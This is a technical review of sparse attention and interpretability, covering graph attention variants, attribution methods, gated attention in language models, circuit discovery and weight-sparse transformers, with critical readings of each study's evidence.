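On the same scores, the q-softmax never gives more zeros than α-entmax, because it excludes only the items that α-entmax is certain to exclude. The q-softmax's zeros are also more stable, because removing a neighbour can bring an excluded one back only if the removed neighbour had the top score.

Training removes most of the difference, since a model can learn to rescale its scores. Multiplying the four scores by 1/0.7 would make the q-softmax at q = 2 return exactly the sparsemax weights. When da Costa and Modenesi trained models with both functions on the same graph, sparsemax set 42.7% of the weights to zero and the q-softmax 43.1%.

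In LTGA, q is 1 + tanh(a), where a is a trainable number that starts at 0. So q starts at 1, which gives softmax, and stays between 0 and 2. One variant learns a separate q for each head. Another uses a small network to compute q for each link from the two nodes that the link joins.

### Eight benchmarks, two with zeros

Da Costa and Modenesi tested LTGA on eight datasets, with ten training runs on each. Three are citation networks, three are small collections of university web pages, and one is a product network, Amazon-Ratings. The eighth, Roman-Empire, is a graph of the words in a Wikipedia article, and the task is to predict each word's grammatical role.

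The per-link variant had the best average rank of seven methods, 2.75 against 3.19 for GAT. But the Friedman test, which checks whether such differences in rank could easily arise by chance, gave p = 0.199, so there was no significant overall gain. On individual datasets, the variant was significantly more accurate than GAT and GATv2 only on Amazon-Ratings and Roman-Empire:

| Attention | Average accuracy, all eight | Roman-Empire | Amazon-Ratings |
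|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (GATv2) | 60.5% | 71.0% | 41.7% |
| q-softmax, q learned per head | 60.4% | 72.5% | 42.5% |
| q-softmax, q learned per link | 61.7% | 72.4% | 42.8% |
| α-entmax, α tuned for each dataset | 62.2% | 73.1% | 44.7% |
| Softmax, with each link's score multiplied by a learned number | 62.0% | 73.8% | 44.0% |

The softmax model with rescaled scores has as many parameters as the per-link LTGA model and can't assign a weight of zero, yet it outperformed that model on both graphs where q changed. Da Costa and Modenesi therefore withdraw their claim that the per-link gain comes from the shape of the attention, and attribute the gain to the extra parameters. H2GCN, which doesn't use normalised attention, averaged 70.4%.

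The often-quoted result that 42% of attention weights are exactly zero holds only for the Roman-Empire graph, where the per-head q settled at about 1.80 and the share was 42.4%. On Amazon-Ratings, q reached 1.44, but only 1.2% of the weights were zero. On the other six graphs, q stayed within 0.001 of 1 and no weights were zero.

Softmax was best on the citation networks, where accuracy fell as q rose, but not on all six graphs. On two of the web-page graphs, Cornell and Wisconsin, a fixed q of 2 did better than the learned index. Training on those two stopped after 23 to 27 passes through the data, and q was held at 1 for the first 20, so it had almost no time to change.

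### Were the pruned links noise?

Da Costa and Modenesi tested what the zeros did by changing the attention of the trained per-head model on Roman-Empire without retraining it. Setting q to 1 restored every link and lowered accuracy from 72.4% to 65.4%, a loss of 7.1 points before rounding. Pruning the same share of each neighbourhood at random lowered accuracy to 59.4%, which is 6.0 points worse than restoring every link. The abstract says that random pruning "costs 13.0 more", but 13.0 points is the total loss relative to the learned pruning, not a further loss on top of the 7.1.

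The random control is good evidence that the zeros are selective. The 7.1-point difference is harder to interpret, because setting q to 1 also changes the weights of neighbours that were never pruned. A neighbour scoring 1 below the top gets 13% of the top neighbour's weight at q = 1.8, but 37% under softmax (q = 1). The Amazon-Ratings results suggest that this reweighting affects performance. Setting q to 1 there lowered the score by 0.7 points, although only about 1% of the weights had been zero and random pruning at that rate did not lower it.

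The trained model had also adapted to its zero weights. A model that used q = 1 throughout training reached 70.7% on Roman-Empire with every link in place, so most of the 7.1-point drop comes from the switch after training rather than from harm done by the links themselves.

Da Costa and Modenesi also checked whether the pruned links joined nodes of different classes. Of the links that every head pruned, 9.3% in the first layer and 1.0% in the second joined nodes of the same class, compared with about 43.5% of the links that survived. This gap probably overstates how selective the pruning is. By their own figures, only about 5% of the links in Roman-Empire join nodes of the same class. The model also adds a link from every node to itself, which always matches, and these links probably raise the share among the survivors. Neither figure for the pruned links is striking compared with 5%, and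 they rest on only 27 and 78 labelled links per run. Links between classes can also be informative, since an article next to a word is a good clue that the word is a noun.

The heads also tend to prune different links. Only 0.1% to 0.3% of links got a weight of zero from every head, little more than the roughly 0.1% expected if eight heads each pruned 42% of the links independently. Nearly every neighbour therefore still contributes through at least one head. The tests show that this model predicts better with its own choice of zeros than with random ones, but they don't show that the pruned neighbours have no effect on its decisions.

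### One gate per link

An older method avoids disagreement between heads by giving each link a single on-off gate for the whole model. Ye and Ji (2019), in *Sparse Graph Attention Networks*, trained the gates to minimise

prediction error + λ × (number of open gates).

The count of open gates is called an *L0 penalty*. With λ = 0.001, closing a gate lowers the total loss if it raises the error by less than 0.001. A node's link to itself always stays open. In an ordinary graph, where links have no strengths, each node gives its open links equal weight, so a node with three open neighbours gives a weight of 0.25 to each of them and to itself. A reader can see which links the model uses, but not how they rank in importance.

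Ye and Ji justify sharing a gate across heads and layers with results from a two-layer, eight-head GAT, which gives each link 16 weights. On Cora and Citeseer, the variance of those weights was close to zero for most links.

A count is hard to minimise because it changes in jumps. *A Survey on Graph Structure Learning* (2021) notes that the exact problem is generally NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it efficiently in every case. One substitute is to penalise the total size of the link weights, which is easier to minimise. Ye and Ji's model uses another, developed by Louizos and colleagues, which replaces each gate during training with a random number that varies smoothly but can still be exactly 0.

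Their model removed about 50% to 80% of the links from two large graphs, the protein network PPI and a graph of Reddit posts, while keeping accuracy similar. On graphs where linked nodes tend to belong to different classes, it removed more than 88% of the links and was considerably more accurate than GAT.

A closed gate is stronger evidence than a zero in one head, because no information crosses that link anywhere in the model. But Ye and Ji call a link irrelevant to the task if accuracy is similar or better without it, and accuracy is an average over the graph. If two neighbours supply the same information, the penalty favours closing one of the links, even though a model without the penalty might use both. The 80% of links that can be removed from a large graph may be mostly redundant, and a redundant link can still have influenced a particular decision in the original model.

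### Scoring a link by its paths

Shin, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* that ordinary softmax attention weights may be good enough to explain predictions, and that people have been reading them badly. Earlier work usually averaged a link's weights over layers and heads, which ignores where the link is in relation to the node whose prediction is being explained.

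GATT uses the *computation tree*. The target node is at the root, the nodes it attends to in the last layer are one level down, the nodes those attend to in the layer before are below them, and so on. The same link can appear in several places in the tree. GATT takes the link's weight at each appearance, multiplies it by the weights on the path from there to the root, and adds up the results.

In their example, the target is node 27 of a two-layer model. The link from node 40 has a weight of 0.25 in the second layer, which counts in full. It also has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer, but that information then has to pass through node 27's link to itself, which has a weight of 0.25. The score is

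0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475.

The plain average would be 0.575. If a more distant link, from node 70 to node 40, had a weight of 0.9 in both layers, its plain average would be higher, at 0.9. But its second-layer weight can't affect node 27, and its first-layer weight counts only after being multiplied by 0.25, so GATT would give the link 0.225.

Shin and colleagues tested faithfulness by picking 100 target nodes per dataset. For each link that could affect a target, they set the attention score to zero and measured how much the probability of the predicted class fell. These are the correlations between that fall and the link's score in two-layer models:

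| Dataset | GAT: GATT | GAT: average | GATv2: GATT | GATv2: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| PubMed | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Arxiv | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Cornell | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

GATT beats the average in every row, which is strong evidence against averaging. Shin and colleagues conclude that attention-based graph networks are "highly explainable". The table supports this for GAT but hardly for GATv2, where the correlations are weak. GATT did better at ranking the links that changed GATv2's predicted class above those that didn't. On Cora it scored 0.96, compared with 0.62 for the average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

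The test may be part of the problem. Setting a link's score to zero still leaves it with a positive softmax weight, and increases that weight if the original score was negative.

Much of GATT's advantage comes from where the links are. When Shin and colleagues added up a link's weight over all its appearances in the tree without multiplying by the later weights, the correlation for GAT on Cora was already 0.77. Nearby links appear more often, so they would tend to score higher even if all attention weights were equal. The comparisons with averaged and random scores therefore don't measure how much the learned weights add, which may be very little on a graph like Cora, where those weights can be close to equal.

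Shin and colleagues used softmax, but the same sum also works with sparse attention. A link scores exactly zero if every path from it to the target contains a zero weight. This is much stronger evidence that the link is unused than a zero in one layer, but it is not conclusive, because a node can also affect the output by changing another link's score, as "not" did in the "not good" example.

### Tests of sparse graph attention as explanation

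Naber compared several sparse methods, including α-entmax, top-k masking, Ye and Ji's gates and his own method, MapSelect. In MapSelect, an extra attention layer selects links within a budget, and two further layers then classify the nodes using only those links. The budget can be a maximum number of links per node or a percentage of all the links in the graph.

To measure faithfulness, he followed the attention weights through the layers to get a score for each node, much as GATT does for links. He then replaced the features of low-scoring nodes with random ones and calculated the share of predictions that stayed the same, which is called *fidelity*.

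Ye and Ji's gates often did best on this measure, though MapSelect with a budget per node did better on the dense Amazon Photo graph. Naber judged α-entmax suboptimal. Removing about 40% of the links usually lowered accuracy by less than 5%, and fidelity tended to rise with the share of links removed.

Some of that rise comes from how fidelity is measured. If a node keeps only its link to itself, no other node's features can affect its prediction, so fidelity is perfect even if the prediction is wrong. Fidelity was highest where Naber had removed most of the links and accuracy was lowest. He therefore also plotted fidelity against accuracy, and there MapSelect improved fidelity more consistently than the other methods.

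Naber's synthetic dataset, BA-Shapes, is a random graph of 300 nodes with 80 five-node "houses" attached. The model has to identify each node's position in a house, if it has one, and the known correct explanation is the links within that house. With MapSelect's per-node budget, agreement with this explanation improved until about 60% of the links had been removed, then fell.

Yet even with all the links removed, the models were about 85% accurate, compared with 43% for always guessing the largest class. Every node in this dataset starts with the same feature, so the only available evidence is the graph's structure. The models all began with an ordinary graph layer that combined information from neighbours before any pruning. Their predictions therefore still depended on the links between different nodes, even though those links had zero weight in the later layers.

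## Whether sparse attention makes heads and circuits easier to understand

Zero attention weights are weak evidence about which words drove a decision, but they may still help show what a head does and how information moves through the model. Both questions concern the vectors inside the model, and a position with zero weight contributes nothing to the head's weighted sum of value vectors.

### Head roles in translation models

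Correia and colleagues studied the roles of attention heads in translation models where each head learned its own α. These models beat the softmax models by 0.11 to 0.91 points on the four language pairs in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations.

Some heads in the English-to-German models had roles that are easy to describe. One kind attends to the previous token, another attends to the question mark when the current token is a question word, and a third joins the pieces of words that the model's vocabulary splits. For this last role, Correia and colleagues scored each head by the largest share of attention that any piece gives to the rest of its word.

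| Role | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Learned α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the previous token (median) | 93.5% | 94.4% | 95.9% |
| Weight on the question mark | 98.5% | 97.0% | 99.5% |
| Best score for joining word pieces | 80% or less | 85.6% | 89.8% |

The first two roles are just as easy to see in the softmax model. The question-mark head learned an α of 1.05, which is almost softmax, so zeros contribute very little to the clarity of its role. The word-joining head is better evidence that sparsity makes heads easier to understand. Its high α of 1.91 helped Correia and colleagues notice it. It usually attends only to the current token, but when a word is split into pieces, it spreads its weight over two or three of them.

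Correia and colleagues also found that heads in the sparse models were more diverse. They measured diversity by taking the entropy of the heads' average weights and subtracting the average entropy of the individual heads. The result is zero if all the heads have the same weights, and it rises as their weights become more different.

This measure also rises when heads become sharper. Suppose one head gives two words weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6. Their diversity is 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the weights sharpen to 0.9 and 0.1 for the first head and 0.1 and 0.9 for the second, the diversity rises to 0.53, although each head still prefers the same word. Some of the reported diversity may therefore come from sharper weights rather than greater differences in which words the heads prefer.

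### A summariser that could lose most of its heads

A head can have a clear role that the model doesn't need. Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019) investigated this in *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization*, studying 64 heads in a transformer that summarises news articles. Half the heads were in the part that processes the article and half in the part that generates the summary.

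In one softmax summarisation model, a head appeared to specialise in place names. But the heads most focused on named entities gave them only about 30% of their weight, while named entities made up about 10% of the text. A second model, trained from a different random start, had no place-name head. Removing any single head from the first model did not significantly change the quality of its summaries, except for one head that had been specially trained to copy words from the article.

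Sparsemax seemed to fix much of this. In the part of the model that reads the article, 97% of the attention weights became zero, and the summaries scored almost the same on a standard measure of overlap (38.73, against 38.76 with softmax). The heads' roles also became sharper, and nine heads now made a significant difference when Baan and colleagues removed them one at a time.

They then trained the models further with a penalty for each head that stayed in use. They could remove 43 of the sparse model's 64 heads, compared with 34 of the softmax model's. They had expected to remove fewer from the sparse model, since its heads looked more important. The difference is larger when only sparsemax heads are counted. The sparse model still used softmax for eight heads in its top layer, and none of those were removed, so it lost 43 of its 56 sparsemax heads, or 77%.

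The comparison isn't exact, because Baan and colleagues chose a different penalty strength for each model and the pruned sparse model scored slightly lower (38.45 against 38.67). Even so, the result makes it hard to treat a sharp role as a sign that a head is important. Removing one head from a finished model tests whether the remaining heads are enough as they are, while pruning with further training lets them learn to replace the removed ones. One of the ten surviving heads in the part that reads the article had a very clear role, attending almost exclusively to the word "the", but nobody could say what purpose this served.

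### Why penalising softmax weights fails

Sparsemax and α-entmax set some attention weights to zero, but neither minimizes the number of attention edges. An obvious way to minimize it is to train a softmax model with a penalty on its attention weights.

A penalty that makes softmax attention sparse is hard to find. The weights for each query add up to 1 whatever the scores are, so penalising their total changes nothing. Penalising the number of positive weights also changes nothing, because softmax makes every weight positive. Penalising entropy would concentrate the weights, but the small ones would remain positive, and a model can compensate for a small weight with a large value vector.

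*SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) explains why deleting the small weights after training isn't safe. A softmax model can predict correctly as long as the relevant item has some weight. Training doesn't require that weight to be the largest, so a threshold can drop the relevant item and keep an irrelevant one.

Lei and colleagues instead put an on-off gate on every attention edge. The gate between a query q and a key k opens at random with probability

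σ(q · k),

where σ is the sigmoid function. The head computes softmax weights as usual, then multiplies each one by its gate, which is 1 or 0. Training penalises open gates. During training, a smooth approximation of the on-off choice supplies the gradient.

The gate uses the same dot product as the softmax score but separates items much more sharply. Suppose two items have dot products of 4 and −4 with the query, and the keys have 64 entries. Softmax attention divides the dot products by 8, the square root of 64, so the scores are 0.5 and −0.5 and the first item gets only 2.7 times the weight of the second. The gates use the undivided dot products, so they open with probabilities of 98% and 2%.

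These gates depend on the input, so an edge can be open in one sentence and closed in another, unlike Ye and Ji's graph gates, described earlier, which were fixed for each link once training ended.

### A test against known causes

SPARTAN is a *world model*, which predicts what the objects in a scene will do next. In a simulation, the experimenter knows which objects affect which and can check the open gates against this.

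Information can also pass through several layers, so Lei and colleagues count the paths between objects. Much as in attention rollout, they take each layer's grid of gates, add a link from every object to itself, and multiply the grids together. Each entry of the result is the number of paths from one object to another, and training penalises the total.

They compared the resulting graph with the true one and counted the edges that differed:

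| Setting | SPARTAN | Softmax with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the game Pong | 1.51 | 6.37 |
| Physics simulation | 1.17 | 6.29 |
| Real traffic, compared with human labels | 6.84 | 10.6 |

Lei and colleagues gave the softmax model an advantage by choosing the threshold that best matched the reference graph. SPARTAN still matched the graph much better, and its predictions were about as accurate as the softmax model's or slightly more accurate.

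A graph that matches the simulation isn't necessarily faithful to the model. If a softmax model uses an irrelevant object, a faithful map would include that object and score badly. This may partly explain the softmax model's score. When Lei and colleagues removed irrelevant objects from the scenes, the softmax model's errors changed much more than SPARTAN's. The gates probably improved the model itself as well as making it easier to read.

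### Gates in a language model

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, by Draye, Lei and colleagues, applies these gates to language models that have already been trained. The gates need no new parameters because they reuse the queries and keys, so the original weights load directly. Training then minimises

the expected number of open gates, subject to loss ≤ τ.

The expected number of open gates is the sum of the gates' probabilities of opening. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and τ is the highest loss that Draye and colleagues accept. They count the edges in each layer separately, whereas SPARTAN counts the paths through all the layers.

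To enforce the limit, they minimise

expected open gates + λ × (loss − τ)

and adjust λ as they go. When the loss is above τ, λ rises and training concentrates on prediction. When the loss is below τ, λ falls and training closes more gates. Nobody has to choose the number of edges in advance. That matters because, as the section on top-k masking explained, a fixed number per query would suit this task badly.

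| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Length of training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Loss limit τ | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention edges left open | 0.22% | 0.44% |

If the percentage refers to the permitted edges per head, an average GPT-2 head keeps about five of the 2,080 in a 64-token text. An average OLMo head keeps about 580 of the 131,328 in a 512-token text, or slightly more than one per token. Both models ended within 0.01 of their limits.

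Draye and colleagues describe this as retaining the original loss, which is nearly right. *Perplexity*, the exponential of the loss, is about 2% higher than before at GPT-2's limit and about 4% higher at OLMo's. The sparse OLMo scored close to the original on the benchmarks they tried. In a preliminary test on texts of up to 8,192 tokens, a version of LLaMA 3.2 with about 0.4% of its edges open found hidden passkeys 92.2% of the time, compared with 92.5% for a dense version.

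### Smaller circuits

Draye and colleagues then looked for *circuits*, small sets of components that account for a particular behaviour. One of their prompts is "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13", which the model should continue with a number above 63. A corrupted version changes 1363 to 1301. Using *activation patching*, they put one component's output from the corrupted run into the original run and measured how much the model's preference for the right numbers fell.

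They ranked the components by this effect, kept the highest-ranked ones, froze the rest, and counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90% of the preference.

In one test, GPT-2 had to continue a string of letters that it had already seen once. The sparse model needed 9 heads, while the original needed 61 of its 144. The sparse model's heads also had a recognisable pattern, in which each token attends to a single earlier one at a fixed distance. Researchers call these *induction heads*, and they copy what followed the current token the last time it appeared. The reduction in heads was smaller on the other tasks, where the sparse circuits of both models had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

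The head counts are better evidence than the edge counts. The sparse GPT-2 starts with about 450 times fewer open edges than the original, so its circuits would almost have to contain fewer edges. The penalty doesn't count heads, so the circuits could have needed as many heads as before.

The method may also overstate the size of the dense circuits. It ranks components one at a time, and Mirzanejad's example showed that the items that matter most individually need not form the best set. If several heads in the dense model perform the same function, removing one may have little effect, which lowers the ranking of all of them. A better search might find a dense circuit with fewer than 61 heads. Draye and colleagues show most directly that a simple search works better on the sparse model, which is useful in itself.

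### Tracing one concept to another

Heads are large units, so Draye and colleagues also traced individual *features*, which are learned patterns in a model's internal vectors that tend to match recognisable concepts, such as size or opposition. They used *cross-layer transcoders*, separate networks trained to imitate the model's feed-forward parts using only a few active features at a time. This produced an *attribution graph*, in which each link shows how strongly one feature influences another.

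When two features are at different words, attention has to carry the influence between them, and in the dense model that influence may be spread across dozens of heads. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", more than 40 heads in the original GPT-2 carried 80% of the influence of the features for "large" on the answer "small". In the sparse version, five heads carried 80%, and all five moved information from "large" straight to the last position.

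Across ten such graphs, covering 90% of the influence took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs. The program could skip most pairs because a closed gate carries nothing, whereas it would still have to check a pair with a tiny softmax weight. Skipping them cut the time per graph from several hours to several minutes, which is probably the most practical benefit of exact zeros in the study.

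The graphs depend on the transcoders, which only approximate the model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a small artificial model whose true circuit is known. The transcoders could turn a multi-step circuit into a sum of one-step circuits that produced the same behaviour. The five heads above may still be right, but a short, direct route like theirs needs checking by another method.

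### Which model does the circuit explain?

The sparse circuit explains the retrained model, and Draye and colleagues measured how much it has in common with the original GPT-2. About 40% to 50% of the most important heads were the same. How this compares with chance depends on the number of heads compared. Two random sets of 20 heads out of 144 would share about 14% on average, and two random sets of 60 would share 42%. For individual edges, the overlap between a sparse head and the strongest weights of its dense counterpart was 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for heads matched at random.

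Draye and colleagues want the model to reorganise its computation into something simpler, and they say they aren't trying to preserve the original circuit. That is a reasonable aim for someone who will go on to use the sparse model, but it doesn't help much to explain why the original model, if already in use, gave a particular answer.

Retraining also limits what the sparsity shows about ordinary attention. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey whose many authors include Draye, take the result as a sign that many attention patterns may be redundant noise. But, as with the graph models, the original model may have used an edge that the retrained model learned to work without.

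### What still passes a closed gate

A closed gate stops an item's value from reaching the head's output, but the item still counts in the softmax denominator. In the soup example, suppose only the gate for "soup" is open. The weight on "soup" stays at 0.644, so with a value of 4 it contributes 2.58. Deleting "cold" from the head would raise that weight to 0.844 and the contribution to 3.38, even though the gate for "cold" was already closed.

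These zeros therefore give a weaker guarantee than those of α-entmax, where removing an excluded item changes nothing. The same dilution occurs with softpick. A circuit diagram that shows only the open edges omits this dilution.

The gates also have the advantage of acting after softmax, so the remaining weights needn't sum to one, and a head whose output wouldn't be useful can close all its gates. This probably explains why the sparse GPT-2 lost the attention sinks in its later layers.

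Draye and colleagues warn that sparse circuits do not fully explain a model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues make a similar point about circuits in general. Few circuits are small and also both necessary for a behaviour and sufficient to produce it, and they estimate that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in behaviour. The parts of the model that a circuit leaves out can handle unusual cases, which may matter most to an auditor.

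### Explaining dense attention as it is

Another approach tries to explain a model's attention scores without changing the model. A map of attention weights, sparse or dense, shows where a head attends but not why. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) investigates why heads attend where they do in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic.

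They start from the fact that a score is a product of two vectors, one from the query's position and one from the key's. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum of products, one for every pair of features. (There are also terms for constants and for whatever the features fail to capture.)

One of their prompts introduces an "Aunt Mary Sue" and later stops after "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". With invented numbers, the score that links the last "Mary" to "Sue" might break down like this:

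| Feature at the last "Mary" | "Comes after Mary" at "Sue" | "Name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sue" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" | 0.2 | 1.5 |

The total is 3.8, and most of it comes from two separate matches, one for whatever followed "Mary" last time and one for the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues found this pattern, with both matches strong and the cross terms weak, though they say the full breakdown has several more terms.

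They also measure how much each head contributes to a link between two features. This *head loading* is the attention weight multiplied by the effect of the head's value and output matrices on the features, so, like norm-based analysis, it accounts for more than the weight.

The method produces explanations that experiments can test. For a prompt about an Aunt Sally, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in their effect on attention scores. The model stopped answering "Sally" and gave generic names for aunts instead. They also asked the model whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they clashed. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

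Kamath and colleagues used one prompt close to Draye and colleagues' own. Claude had to give the opposite of "petit" in French, and a limited group of heads carried the change from small to large. When the researchers suppressed the features for "opposite", the model began to predict synonyms of "petit". So researchers can get much the same account of how a model finds an opposite from an ordinary dense model, but it takes more work.

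Dense attention makes heads and circuits harder to understand. To change the answer in the Aunt Sally case, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending, a later one compensates. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they had to intervene on fewer than half as many.

Explaining a token's score doesn't fully explain its weight either, because softmax makes each weight depend on every token's score. A token that scores 3.8 gets by far the largest weight if every other token scores 0, but if another token scores 5.8, that token gets over seven times as much weight. The method can list the reasons for every score, but someone still has to look through them to find out why the other tokens got less weight.

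### Sparse connections instead of sparse attention

A more drastic option is to make the whole network sparse, as Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). "Weights" here are the learned numbers in the model's matrices, not attention weights. After each training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, about one in 1,000 remained.

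A zero of this kind removes a connection for every input, while an attention weight may be zero for one input and nonzero for another. The attention still uses softmax, so it stays dense.

Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform it when everything outside the circuit was fixed at its average value. At the same overall accuracy, the sparse models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the dense models' circuits. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the model in place severely reduced performance on its task.

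In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Near the start of the network, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key, to find the mark, and the second as its value, to copy the type. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It explains much more than an attention map, which would show only that the head attended to the opening mark.

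### An understandable head with dense attention

Another of these circuits shows that a head can be understood without being sparse. Its task is to decide whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. One head has a query close to zero and the same key at every token, so it gives every token about the same weight and would look useless on a heat map.

One head's value responds to opening brackets. Averaging that value over the text gives a rough measure of the list's nesting depth, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate two closing brackets. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.1 in 20 tokens but only 0.01 in 200 tokens, which may be too low.

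Gao and colleagues used this account to predict two of the model's mistakes correctly. A long nested list diluted the average and made the model close only one bracket, and unmatched brackets in an earlier comment made it close too many. Dense models of similar ability were also vulnerable to long lists. Few attention maps have led to predictions this specific. The explanation came from knowing what the head's query, key and value contained, and removing the small attention weights would have broken the mechanism.

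Gao and colleagues say that circuit size is only a proxy for how easy a circuit is to understand. They interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. They also criticise the work of Kamath and colleagues, arguing that dense head loadings don't usually lead to simple circuits because several heads tend to share a task.

Gao and colleagues' sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and the researchers don't expect the approach ever to reach the most capable models. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* calls the computing requirement "terrible" but defends the method as a straightforward way to be sure that the interactions between parts really are few. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*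 (2025) acknowledges that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained.

A circuit found in a new sparse model may explain little about the dense models people use. To address this, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with *bridges* that translate between their internal vectors. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed that change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. They call this work preliminary.

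### Can pruning invent a circuit?

In February 2026, the post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reported a replication of the main results on weight-sparse models, along with evidence that the circuits may not match what the full model computes (LessWrong (Curated & Popular), 2026). Pruning achieved a low loss even on a nonsense task. Attention patterns that were important in the full model could be missing from the pruned one, and the same node could play a different role in each.

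The nonsense task is the most worrying of these. A circuit search deletes parts of the model so that what remains does the task well. With enough parts to choose from, the search may produce a small, readable circuit that does the task even if the full model never worked that way.

This objection applies less directly to Draye and colleagues, who rank components by their effect in the full model and don't train the selection. But they also freeze everything outside the circuit and judge the circuit by whether it preserves the model's preference between answers. That test alone can't show that the components work the same way when the rest of the model is running.

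One possible response is to avoid choosing a task. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* uses an automated process, run by a language model, to test whether individual connections in these networks are understandable over the full range of training text. This approach would catch a component that looks simple on one task but does something else on other text. Another version of the work has a more cautious title, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026).

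Ordinary models may also be less tangled than they look. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a model's feed-forward parts describe its computation as sparsely as features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to separate features. They used these neurons to trace circuits without retraining the models. Their result is about neurons, so it doesn't show how many attention heads a dense circuit needs. But it is a reason to check, before retraining a model to get a smaller circuit, whether analyzing the original in different units would give one.
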